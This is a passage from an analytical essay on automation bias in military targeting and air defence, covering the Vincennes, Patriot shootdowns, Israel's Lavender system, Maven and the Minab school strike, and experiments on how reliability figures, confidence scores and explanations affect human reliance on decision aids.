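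For a long time Gordievsky was the only Western source on the project. Fischer considers him mostly reliable because British intelligence found no significant inaccuracies in 150 interviews with him, although his information about an alleged spy in Cyprus proved wrong. He had first-hand knowledge of the London station but not of how the Politburo read its briefings.

If Soviet leaders raised the readiness of their forces because of the score, they made an error of commission. It seems at least as likely that they were already afraid and that the project made their fear look like the result of measurement. There is much better evidence that people in London who did not believe in the danger supplied reports that made it look real.

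### What Aegis displayed on the Vincennes

Far better evidence survives from the USS Vincennes, because the ship's Aegis system recorded its own data. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's investigation in 1988, compared the tapes with the crew's statements:

| Shortly before the missiles were fired | Aegis recordings | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | About 12,000 feet and climbing | About 7,800 feet and descending |
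| Speed | About 380 knots | About 450 knots |
| Transponder signal | Only a type that civilian aircraft use | Also a military signal associated with F-14s |

Aegis did not identify the aircraft as an airliner, although some later writers, including Kahn and colleagues, say it did. Military aircraft also send the civilian type of signal, called Mode III, so the system could not tell from it what the aircraft was. The crew first labelled the track "unknown, assumed enemy", and people, not the software, later decided that it was an F-14. Aegis supplied a position, speed, altitude and code, which together suggested an airliner to anyone who read them correctly.

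The claim probably comes from Fogarty's conclusion that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Captain Rogers might not have fired if he had used only its information.

The mistaken military reading came from how the crew used the equipment. To read an aircraft's transponder, an operator placed an electronic window over it on the screen, which stayed there until the operator moved it. The operator had placed the window near Bandar Abbas as the airliner took off and left it there, so he probably picked up the signal of a military aircraft on the ground and attributed it to the airliner.

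The large screens in front of Rogers showed each aircraft's position and heading but not its altitude. An operator had to call up the altitude as a number on a small display and remember the previous number to tell whether the aircraft was climbing.

Fogarty's report explains the rest as "scenario fulfillment". After the crew heard that the aircraft was an F-14, the officer calling out its range and altitude seems to have distorted the data in an "unconscious attempt to make available evidence fit a preconceived scenario". The crew already had reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence had warned of a possible attack around the 4 July holiday, Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, the ship was already in a gunfight, and the aircraft did not answer the ship's radio warnings. Rogers also had good reason to fear holding fire for too long. The year before, two Iraqi missiles had hit another American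 ship in the Gulf, the USS Stark, killing 37 sailors, and the Navy had ended her captain's career.

Scenario fulfilment is plausible but nearly impossible to test, because it can explain any mistake that matches what someone expected. In Cox's more mechanical account, Rogers asked about an outdated track number and got the altitude of a different aircraft. Both explanations could be true, since one wrong answer could have started a belief that stress then sustained. But they imply different faults. If the track number was the main cause, the crew read a correct figure for the wrong aircraft, and a calmer crew could have made the same mistake.

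By the Navy's account, the crew mainly failed to use correct information on their consoles. If Cox is right about the track number, Rogers also made an error of commission when he acted on the report of "descending". Aegis did not advise anyone to fire in either account.

### Patriot in 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its computer classifies each object by features such as speed, height and flight path, and can then recommend firing, so the Patriot crews of 2003 received something close to advice. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it.

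On 23 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery signalled the aircraft to identify itself as friendly and received no reply, probably because the Tornado's transponder had lost power. The Patriot crew believed a missile was coming at them and had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing both men on board the Tornado.

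In findings published in 2004, the British board of inquiry criticised the classification rules, which covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were far too broad for the few that Iraq might have. The Iraqi air force did not fly during the invasion, so nearly everything that Patriot classified as an anti-radiation missile would be something else. The crew had no way of knowing this. Their training had concentrated on recognising general types of threat, not on what Iraq had or how to spot a false alarm. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew also had a poor picture of what else was flying. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

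Ten days later, on 2 April, a Patriot shot down an American Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

Paul Scharre reconstructs the second shootdown in *Army of None* (2018). A false track that looked like a ballistic missile appeared, probably because of interference between radars. A commander ordered the launchers from standby to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready, and the missile hit the Navy jet.

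Both shootdowns were errors of commission. In the second, the crew left the automatic mode on and so had in effect accepted the computer's classification before they saw it. Between the two shootdowns, a Patriot radar was tracking an American F-16, and the pilot fired at the radar and damaged it without hurting anyone.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on the Patriot missile system in 2005. It found that Patriot had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and probably destroyed all of them. It also found that the operating procedures were largely automatic and that operators "were trained to trust the system's software". Such procedures suit a heavy missile attack, when people could not keep up. But in 2003 there were few enemy missiles and about 41,000 allied flights, and the board wanted operators to have more control.

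The board estimated that the approximately 60 Patriot batteries in the area could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If the batteries misclassified one in every 100,000 observations, a million observations would produce ten false missiles, more than the nine real ones.

John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot for decades, put more of the blame on the Army. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he writes that tests had revealed the classification problems years earlier, but that the Army neither fixed them properly nor taught crews to expect them. Training consisted largely of drills in set responses, so soldiers learned to operate the console quickly but got little practice in judging whether a classification made sense. The Army had automated most of the work and left inexperienced soldiers to supervise it, which is close to what Parasuraman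 and Riley call abuse.

In Hawley's account, the crews trusted the system about as much as the Army had taught them to, and they had no information that would have helped them tell when to trust it less. This makes it hard to describe them as simply too trusting.

### What case records can and cannot establish

Investigations usually begin after something has gone badly wrong, so the files contain many more disasters than successes. Patriot is unusual because some of the successes are on record. Two of its eleven known engagements in 2003 killed allied airmen, or 18 per cent, but it shot down only about one allied aircraft for every 20,000 flights. Neither figure shows how readily crews accepted false classifications, because that also depends on how many they rejected. If they fired on two, they accepted every false classification if they saw only those two, but rejected 98 per cent if they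 saw a hundred.

Cases in which people rejected a correct warning are probably the most likely to be missing from these records, because nobody opens an inquiry when a crew ignores a correct classification and the enemy turns away. Some cases are famous, such as the one in 1941 when radar operators detected the Japanese aircraft approaching Pearl Harbor and their officer told them not to worry.

Knowing the outcome also changes how people judge a decision. When Soviet forces in Europe went on alert during Able Archer, the American officers in charge did not respond, and the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board wrote that they had acted correctly, though out of instinct. If an attack had followed, the same inaction would probably have ended their careers. Investigators could reduce this bias by giving officers the recorded data from an incident without the outcome, mixed with data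 from real attacks, and asking what they would do.

The organisations that investigate may also have their own interests to protect. For the Navy, a stressed crew is a more convenient explanation than a badly designed display on its newest cruisers. Sagan similarly criticises officials who blamed a cheap chip or the wrong tape. Hawley was criticising his own employer, which is one reason to take him seriously.

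A single well-documented case can refute a claim that something never happens. The Tornado shootdown shows that a fully trained crew can follow a false classification and kill allies. A few safe outcomes are much weaker evidence that a disaster cannot happen. In June 1980, Brown assured Carter that there was "no chance" of a false alert leading to an irreversible action. He could point to four recent false alerts that officers had handled safely. If each had carried the same independent risk of disaster, four safe outcomes would be compatible, at the usual 95 per cent level, with a risk as high as 53 per cent per alert. A hundred safe outcomes would lower that limit to about 3 per cent, but only for alerts in similarly calm conditions.

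## Reports from the wars in Gaza and Iran

The most detailed accounts of people using AI to work through long lists of targets come from Israel's war in Gaza, which began in October 2023, and the American war against Iran, which began in February 2026. Nearly all of them rely on officers and officials who spoke anonymously. The Vincennes investigators had the ship's own recordings, but neither military has published comparable records from these wars.

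### Lavender and the Gospel

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on a system called Lavender, drawing on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. By their account, Lavender scored nearly everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and at its peak it marked 37,000 people. Another system, the Gospel, proposed buildings to bomb. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that its targeting software had produced 100 new targets a day during the 2021 fighting, whereas officers had previously found about 50 a year in Gaza.

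About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred names from Lavender's list by hand and judged about 90 per cent of them correct. The army then let officers adopt the list without examining why the system had chosen each person. Officers told Abraham that they spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. That may have been the formal rule, but the officers said they spent 20 seconds checking each junior militant and that nobody required more.

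The simplest explanation for the twenty seconds is that confirming the target's sex was the whole task. Neither blind trust nor lack of time explains it very well. One officer told the Guardian, which published the interviews the same day, that he did "dozens of them every day" and added nothing except a stamp of approval. Even 100 names a day would take only 33 minutes at that speed, though he presumably had other work. An officer who only confirms the target's sex may have no opinion of the software at all, because the army has already dropped the search for evidence that an officer with automation bias would skip.

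Some officers trusted the system. One said he had more faith in a statistical mechanism than in a soldier who had just lost a friend. He may have been right, but the system could still have been too inaccurate to use in deciding whom to kill.

The error rate also depended on the threshold commanders chose. One officer said the number of names varied with "where you set the bar" for counting someone as a Hamas operative. Suppose that 98 per cent of the 10,000 highest-scoring names were right, but only 90 per cent of the full list of 37,000. The short list would contain 200 wrong names and the full list 3,700. An officer who approved every name would make 3,500 more mistakes with the full list, which is less than four times as long, even if he trusted the software no more than before.

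Commanders also decided how much a mistake mattered. Leaving bystanders aside, the usual rule for acting on a warning is that a label that is right 90 per cent of the time justifies a strike unless killing the wrong person is more than nine times as bad as sparing a militant. Abraham's sources said the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one junior militant. A New York Times investigation in December 2024 reported that an order on the first day of the war let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilians in each strike. The limit had rarely reached ten in earlier Gaza wars. An officer who applied those values would approve nearly the whole list even if he thought the software mediocre. Training officers to be more sceptical of software wouldn't change those values, which most people would find appalling.

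The estimates of civilian deaths could also be wrong. According to +972, the army sometimes estimated how many people were in a house by taking the number who had lived there before the war and reducing it by the share of the neighbourhood that had left. If half had left, a house of ten people counted as five. But families mostly leave or stay together, so the house would usually have held ten people or nobody. The army also used a program called Where's Daddy? to find out when suspects entered their family homes, and a man is more likely to go home if his family is still there. An officer who read an estimate of five carefully and followed the limit on civilian deaths could therefore still have killed ten people.

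One source said that Lavender's training data was also flawed, because the people who trained the system had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers. Confirming that a target was male could not have revealed this kind of error.

The Gaza reports are mainly evidence about orders and procedures. Some individual officers probably also over-relied on Lavender, but interviews with six people aren't enough to estimate how many.

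### Maven and the pace in Iran

The Pentagon used the Maven Smart System to find the most important targets in Iran and help choose weapons for them, according to American officials cited in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), in Newsweek, reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month.

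Staff choose fixed sites such as bases long before a war, so a rate of a thousand targets a day, or one every 86 seconds, doesn't show how long anyone had to review each target. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a list that Central Command, the headquarters running the war, had built up over decades, with a further human review in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. The review time per target depended on the number of reviewers and the number of new entries. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* cites a Washington Post report that staff had added hundreds of locations to the potential target lists in the preceding weeks.

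Accounts also differ on what the language model in Maven did. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* repeats earlier reports that Anthropic's Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but The New York Times (2026) wrote that Claude helps officers identify points of interest and does not directly create targets. Olson's *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command also used Claude for "simulating battle scenarios". It is unclear whether those simulations changed any plan.

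Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military success. By July the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, had reportedly warned that the target list was mostly exhausted, but Iran was still attacking American forces and tankers in November. If Feldstein is right, leaders over-relied on Maven even where its targets were correct, because they treated its output as evidence that hitting those targets would win the war.

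### The school at Minab

On the first morning, 28 February, at least two missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Airwars (2026), a British group that tracks civilian casualties, has identified 157 people who died, including 123 children. The school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been part of the base.

By 2016 a fence separated the two. But the Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled the building a military target, and officers at Central Command used the data to create the coordinates, people briefed by investigators told The New York Times in March. The Decoder relays a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that wasn't linked to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without correcting the entry.

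Accounts of the school strike disagree about what to blame. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause. Albergotti's sources blamed the people who study satellite pictures and maintain the lists, and he argues that AI would probably have avoided the mistake. In September, Bloomberg reported that officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review blamed old intelligence and imagery, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) gives the fullest summary, but it comes from a partisan newsletter and its headline goes further than its text.

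These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. The label was years old and did not come from software. The United States had made a similar mistake without AI in 1999, when it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the CIA had mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site. In 2026 the software mostly affected how many old labels the military could act on in one day.

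The database entry alone gave a reviewer no reason to reject it, but officers were supposed to check old entries against newer imagery, which could have revealed the error. By 2018, satellite pictures showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school also appeared in a local business listing. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reports that the imagery used was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. If so, the school should have been visible even in that imagery, and either nobody looked closely or the picture was too poor to use. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) calls the use of outdated intelligence a failure to take all feasible precautions.

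Reports differ on whether software warned staff about old intelligence. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN story in which three sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform had repeatedly warned staff to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored the warnings for "expediency". In Bloomberg's account, some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it didn't. The officials in CNN's story ignored a correct warning, which is under-reliance. Bloomberg describes staff who took the absence of a warning as reassurance, which leads to errors of omission. Both accounts could be true, particularly if the platform showed a routine notice about an entry's age while staff expected Maven to flag an actual problem with the entry.

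Routine notices are easy to ignore. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 targets carried one and five of the 600 had changed. Fewer than 1 per cent of the notices would have pointed to a mistake, and anyone who had checked a few dozen would probably have found nothing. Checking them all would still have been worthwhile, and if comparing an entry with a new picture takes an hour, fifty analysts could do it in a twelve-hour day. The real numbers may have been worse, but the United States chose when to start the war, so it also chose how much time its analysts would have. Planners may have had good reasons for the date, such as surprise, but choosing it meant accepting a higher risk of hitting something like a school.

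Other decisions removed people who might have caught the error. Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had cut Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and that no such specialist reviewed the Minab site. American doctrine also makes a full check of the underlying intelligence optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this check on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether anyone carried it out. Two days after the strike, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised "No stupid rules of engagement" (The Intercept, 2026), a line critics often quote. The promise came too late to have caused the mistake, but it suggests what officers thought their superiors wanted.

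Bad data and hurried procedures therefore explain most of what the public knows about Minab. The best evidence that individuals relied too much on Maven is one outlet's report, based on anonymous sources, that staff believed it would flag old intelligence.

The Pentagon had not released any findings on the strike by late November. Cooper told Congress in May that the investigation was nearly finished and conceded only that the explosion "correlated" with an American strike. Lawmakers demanded the results in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The nearest substitute is a 13 May report by the Pentagon's Inspector General, which found that the department had systematically failed to implement its own programme for reducing civilian harm, according to ScheerPost's *The Investigation Into the Minab Elementary School Bombing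 Is Done* (2026). That supports the explanation based on procedures, but it doesn't show what happened to this target.

### What Palantir changed in Maven

Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a function that rechecks the intelligence for reasons to disqualify a target and is meant to "flag inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human review missed".

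Whether this would have saved the school depends on which sources the function can read. The database entry was wrong but internally consistent, so a program that checked only that database would probably have passed it. A program with access to the analyst's 2019 note, a current satellite image or a public map would have had a good chance of catching the error. Some targeting experts want entries checked automatically against public services such as Google Maps, with a person reviewing any anomaly.

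Maven's function for flagging stale intelligence could also do harm if reviewers stop checking targets themselves. Suppose ten of 1,000 targets are wrong and reviewers working alone catch six, leaving four. If the software catches five and the reviewers rely on it entirely, five wrong targets remain. If the reviewers keep checking as before and their mistakes are independent of the software's, about two remain. Some staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale intelligence before it had this function, so the Pentagon should take the risk of overreliance seriously.

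### A false report about a Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN story based on four anonymous sources, describes a false intelligence report that circulated across the American military in the spring of 2026, during the war. The report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and whoever wrote it had used a chatbot. Forces were preparing to board the ship when the error was discovered. No official finding has confirmed the story.

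If this account is accurate, the case is a better example of individual over-reliance than Lavender or Minab. The author was writing a report rather than working through a queue of names, and the American standard for analysis already required a description of the sources. If the chatbot invented the cargo, a search for the original document would have exposed the error. If it garbled a real document, the author would have had to read that document to find the error. This would be a case of bad data only if the document itself was false.

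The officers who received the report relied on the chatbot indirectly, perhaps without knowing it. Preparing to board was sensible, as launching fighters was at NORAD in 1979, because they could stop the preparations if the claim proved false. Boarding a Chinese ship by mistake might have started a crisis. The error was probably easier to catch because the claim was so alarming, and people look twice at a report of nuclear components. The entry for Minab looked like just another building on a naval base, and several reviews missed the error.

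### Why wartime reports and experiments differ

Soldiers in experiments have seemed more sceptical than the officers in these accounts. In *Black Box Warfare*, Israeli personnel were less willing to approve a strike on a system's information than on a human officer's, and West Point cadets followed an algorithm's wrong advice less than half as often as civilians did. The contrast is partly due to the design of the Israeli experiments, which compared two sources, whereas an officer working through Lavender's list had no list from human analysts to prefer. Still, officers who approved nearly every target in 20 seconds behaved very differently from the soldiers in the experiments, and there are several possible explanations.

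Critics of experiments often point out that nobody dies in them. This difference alone predicts the wrong result, because the fear of killing a child should make officers reject more targets in a real war. It explains the result only if officers are more afraid of letting an enemy go, as many Israelis presumably were after the attack of 7 October 2023. Low stakes don't make people sceptical either. Holbrook's participants had nothing to lose, and they gave way to a robot that gave random advice in most disagreements.

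The soldiers may have taken more care because they knew researchers were watching. Targeting software can also record the officer's name in a log, but officers may take less care if they don't expect anyone to read it.

Participants in the experiments made around a dozen decisions, while a wartime reviewer may make dozens a day for months. Research on attention gives good reason to expect reviewers to check less over time, especially when they have other duties and never learn which approvals were wrong. That decline must explain part of the difference, but it can't explain all of it in Gaza, where the army reportedly dropped the requirement to check after two weeks, before most officers had much time to grow complacent.

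Pressure from superiors is the explanation that best fits the reports. Abraham's sources described commanders demanding more and more targets, and CNN's sources described officials who set warnings aside to save time. In the military experiments, by contrast, participants could refuse a strike without consequences for themselves, and no superior was waiting for a list of targets. Researchers could test this explanation by giving officers the same set of old cases and having a real superior tell half the officers, chosen at random, to finish by noon.

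Leaks also exaggerate the contrast, because people talk to journalists about what troubles them, and a target that a reviewer removed doesn't make the news. As with the Patriot shootdowns, the public doesn't know how many similar mistakes people caught before the one at Minab. But unrepresentative sources are less of a problem for claims about rules than for claims about habits, since six officers would be enough to reveal an order telling everyone to adopt Lavender's list without further checks.

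Orders and procedures probably explain most of the difference, while long queues widen it and leaks exaggerate it. This judgement rests on thin evidence and applies better to Gaza than to Iran. It also implies that a human signature on each target is a poor safeguard. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses gave Congress a similar warning in September.

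### Records that would decide the question

Militaries could settle much of this with logs of who reviewed each target, how long they took, which documents and pictures they opened, what they decided and which orders were in force. Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

| Explanation | What the logs would show |
|---|---|
| Pressure from above | Rejections drop suddenly when an order changes, in every unit that received it |
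| Many decisions | Rejections and review times fall as a shift goes on or the queue grows |
| Trust in the software | Officers check its targets less than equally accurate ones from human analysts |
| Awareness of being studied | Rejections rise when officers know that someone will audit their work |
| Hypothetical stakes | Officers treat the same cases differently in an exercise, even with the same orders and workload |
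| Unrepresentative leaks | Ordinary days show longer reviews and more rejections than the leaked accounts |

The rejection rate alone doesn't show how many mistakes officers caught. If 100 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong and officers reject 100, they may have caught every mistake, or only about ten if they rejected targets at random. Finding out requires investigating a sample of targets afterwards, including rejected ones. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that checking the answer afterwards matters more than whether a human or a machine made the decision. He is surely right when the aim is to learn how far to rely on a tool.

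If a system is wrong 10 per cent of the time, a sample of 1,000 targets would be enough to estimate how often officers approve wrong ones. It would contain about 100 wrong targets, and if officers had approved 80 of them, the true approval rate would probably lie between 72 and 88 per cent. If the system were wrong only once in 1,000 times, the same sample would contain about one wrong target, which is too few for an estimate. An army could instead add known false targets to the queue, as airports do with pictures of weapons in luggage scanners. NORAD's test data reached its live screens in 1979, so the army would have to make certain that no false target could ever reach a weapon.

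## Trials of interface design

Interface designers decide what people see on the screen, though they can't change an officer's orders or give a missile crew more time. They can add the tool's error rate, a confidence score or an explanation, or hold back the recommendation until the user has given an answer. Any of these may change how often people accept the tool's advice. The change improves decisions only if the extra advice people accept is mostly right, or the extra advice they reject is mostly wrong.

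### Better judgement or just more acceptance

Suppose software recommends strikes, and officers accept 60 per cent of the right recommendations and 20 per cent of the wrong ones. After designers add an explanation to each recommendation, officers accept 80 per cent of the right ones, but also 40 per cent of the wrong ones.

If the software is right 95 per cent of the time, the explanation leads officers to hit 190 more genuine targets and 10 more false ones. At 60 per cent, they hit 120 more genuine targets and 80 more false ones. The table gives total harm, counting each missed target as 1. The last column shows the harm with a better explanation, which raises acceptance of right advice to 80 per cent and leaves acceptance of wrong advice at 20 per cent.

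| Software's accuracy | Harm of a wrong strike | No explanation | Explanation raises all acceptance | Explanation raises acceptance of right advice only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 | 390 | 210 | 200 |
| 60% | 1 | 320 | 280 | 200 |
| 95% | 10 | 480 | 390 | 290 |
| 60% | 10 | 1,040 | 1,720 | 920 |

If a wrong strike and a missed one are equally bad, the first explanation helps even when the software is poor. If a wrong strike is ten times as bad, the explanation helps only when the software is right more than about 91 per cent of the time, and at 60 per cent accuracy the explanation does a lot of harm. In that case even the better explanation does not justify using the software, because officers who ignored the software completely would miss 600 genuine targets and cause only 600 units of harm.

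Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate the two kinds of change. Psychonomic Society's *Transparency in AI-assisted systems impacts human decisions* explains the method with an experiment on finding cancer in breast scans. Let H be the share of right recommendations that people accept and F the share of wrong ones. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well people tell right advice from wrong, and bias, written c, measures how reluctant they are to accept any advice:

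d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0, 80 per cent becomes 0.84 and 20 per cent becomes −0.84. In the example, adding the first explanation leaves d′ at 1.09 but lowers c from 0.29 to −0.29, which means that officers have become more willing to strike but no better at judging the advice. The better explanation raises d′ to 1.68.

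Researchers can apply the same measures to shooting, with H as the share of enemies people shoot and F as the share of friends they shoot. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009) describes a Canadian experiment in which 28 army reservists patrolled a simulated village. When their instructions warned of a general threat, they reported more enemies. They did not become significantly better at identifying real enemies, and they mistook slightly more friends and neutral soldiers for enemies. The warning seems mainly to have changed their bias.

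### Telling users how reliable the aid is

The same Canadian project tested an aid for preventing friendly fire. A device on the soldier's rifle sends a laser signal, and a transponder on a friend's helmet replies. A reply identifies a friend, but no reply could mean an enemy, a neutral person or a friend whose transponder isn't working.

Suppose half the figures a soldier meets are enemies, the rest are friends, and a quarter of the friends' transponders fail. A figure that doesn't reply is then an enemy 80 per cent of the time. If half the transponders fail, this drops to 67 per cent. If shooting a friend is three times as bad as letting an enemy go, a soldier with no other information should fire in the first case and hold fire in the second. A soldier who doesn't know the failure rate can't make this adjustment.

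Wang, Jamieson and Hollands tested whether it helps to tell people how reliable the aid is. They calculated the best possible bias given the share of enemies and the points at stake, then compared it with participants' behaviour. According to Bryant, participants had difficulty estimating the aid's reliability themselves. Those told the true figure trusted the aid and relied on it appropriately.

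This changed the participants' bias, which had been the problem, but it would not by itself help a soldier tell which of the silent figures were friends. Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson improved discrimination somewhat by changing how the screen showed the aid's reliability. Participants told friends from enemies better when the symbol dimmed and broke up as the aid became less reliable. They also relied on the aid more appropriately when its answer and its reliability appeared together instead of separately.

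In another of the experiments, changing how people switched the aid on and how it gave its answer affected their trust in it but generally not their reliance on it. A designer who judged those changes only by a trust questionnaire would have overestimated their effect on reliance.

Telling soldiers how reliable the system is is probably the easiest of these remedies, but someone has to know the correct number, which changes with the proportion of enemies among the figures soldiers see. If a quarter of friendly transponders fail, a silent figure is an enemy 80 per cent of the time when half of all figures are enemies, but only 31 per cent of the time when one in ten is.

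### Confidence scores

Unlike an overall reliability figure, a confidence score can vary from one recommendation to the next, so it could help people choose which advice to reject.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports a trial in which 131 students sent uncrewed vehicles on 200 missions. For each mission they chose between two vehicles by comparing travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect them. Software recommended one and was right 75 per cent of the time. About half the students also saw the software's confidence rating, which was either "somewhat" or "highly" confident.

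Students who saw confidence labels accepted less of the advice, whether right or wrong, when the labels showed lower confidence, and they took longer to decide. But overall, their decisions were no more accurate than those of students who saw no labels.

Some invented figures show why labels may achieve so little. Suppose people without labels accept 80 per cent of right advice and 40 per cent of wrong advice. A "highly confident" label raises both figures by ten points, and a "somewhat confident" label lowers both by ten. The software gives each label to half of 1,000 recommendations and is right 75 per cent of the time overall:

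| Accuracy of "highly confident" advice | Accuracy of "somewhat confident" advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | No labels | 750 |
| 90% | 60% | 780 |
| 75% | 75% | 750 |
| 60% | 90% | 720 |

Even good labels add only 30 correct decisions per 1,000, an improvement that could easily go undetected in a trial with 131 students. Meaningless labels change people's behaviour without helping them, and misleading labels reduce correct decisions by as much as good labels increase them. If an opponent manipulated the scores, as Stracuzzi and Speed warned, crews would do the least checking on the cases that most needed it.

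In an earlier trial by McGuirl and Sarter (2006), pilots used an automated adviser to help them respond to ice on their aircraft. Those who saw the adviser's confidence as it changed showed less automation bias than those who knew only its overall reliability. But many reported that they rejected all low-confidence advice, some of which was right. If there are two options, a pilot who always rejects advice that is right 60 per cent of the time will choose correctly only 40 per cent of the time. The pilots seem to have treated low confidence as a sign that the advice was wrong, when it should have prompted them to look harder at the evidence.

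Stating an aid's certainty more precisely doesn't necessarily help people use it. Bartlett and McCarley asked people whether blue or orange dots were more common in an image, with an aid that expressed its certainty as a rating, a percentage or a ratio such as 39 to 1. None of these formats improved how people used the aid. Graded alarms, which have an intermediate level such as "potentially too high", have done better in some experiments. People may find it easier to learn how to respond to an intermediate alarm than to a ratio.

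### Explanations

The best results for explanations come from tasks like directing uncrewed vehicles. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) had participants direct several uncrewed vehicles using software that recommended a first-choice and a second-choice plan. The first choice was wrong in three of eight missions because of outside information such as the commander's intent. When the software revealed more about its recommendations, participants performed better and trusted it more, without taking longer or having more work to do.

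The 2024 trial had similar results. In half of the missions, students saw little more than the importance the software assigned to each of the vehicles' qualities. In the other half, they also saw how it had made its calculations, which conditions it had included and how it predicted those conditions would affect each vehicle. With the fuller display, students used the advice more accurately, decided faster and found the work easier.

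Some trials of this kind have gone less well. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes two in which fuller displays helped people tell right advice from wrong but also made them more inclined to agree with the advice. People improved mostly at accepting right advice and less at rejecting wrong advice. In a third trial, by Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), people became worse at telling right advice from wrong. In another experiment, fuller displays helped people reject wrong advice from a less reliable aid but didn't stop them from following a highly reliable one when it was wrong. They may not have looked at the explanation closely enough to notice the error, as research on attention would predict.

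Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, are more pessimistic. They reviewed 35 experimental studies, about a third on healthcare and five on national security, with 19,774 participants in total. They conclude that explanations may make a system more acceptable but often fail to improve decisions or reduce automation bias. In one study, radiologists saw heatmaps marking the parts of a breast scan that had influenced the software. The heatmaps improved accuracy when the software was right but encouraged over-diagnosis when it was wrong. In another study, none of the several styles of explanation tested significantly improved people's ability to detect wrong advice.

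Romeo and Conti's review may make explanations look somewhat worse than they are, because it included only studies that focused on automation bias or over-reliance and left out those that dealt with trust calibration alone. But the two sets of results may also differ because the explanations were not equally easy to check. A display of fuel, time and weather contains the facts that decide which vehicle is best, so a student can check the recommendation against them. A heatmap shows which parts of the input most affected the software's output, but not whether the software interpreted them correctly. Explanations probably help people tell good advice from bad when they make the advice easier to check, and otherwise mostly make it more persuasive. That would also account for the results from Dzindolet's students, whose explanation gave them no way to check the aid.

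A trial that measures only trust can't distinguish these effects. *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) describes such a trial, run for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which wants to know when people will delegate hard decisions such as combat triage. The researchers asked 263 civilians with no medical training to choose which of several casualties to treat, then to rate a simulated decision-maker that faced similar choices. Some participants saw its explanations, some had to press a button to see them, and some got none.

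Participants trusted the decision-maker more when it had chosen as they would have. Those who got no explanation reported lower trust, but the difference was not statistically significant. Smith and colleagues say that explanations had the greatest effect when participants already agreed with the decision-maker. But in their own estimates, going without an explanation lowered trust more when participants disagreed, though that difference could also easily be due to chance. The scenarios had no right answers, so the results don't show whether the extra trust in a like-minded machine was deserved. An army that chose software by how much its officers trusted it could end up with a tool that repeats their mistakes.

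### Making people answer first

Designers can also make it harder to accept advice without thinking. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tried three ways of doing this. People either saw the AI's suggestion only if they asked for it, had to wait for it, or gave their own answer first and could then change it. The researchers compared these designs with ordinary displays that added an explanation or a statement of uncertainty.

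According to Romeo and Conti, people did about equally well with all the designs when the AI was right. When it was wrong, those who had to ask for its advice, wait for it, or give their own answer first followed it significantly less. This is one of the more encouraging results in this literature because it shows people getting better at telling good advice from bad, not just becoming more reluctant to accept advice.

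Participants performed better with these designs but found them more demanding, and they trusted and preferred the ordinary displays. An armed force that let its operators choose their favourite interface might well get one they perform worse with.

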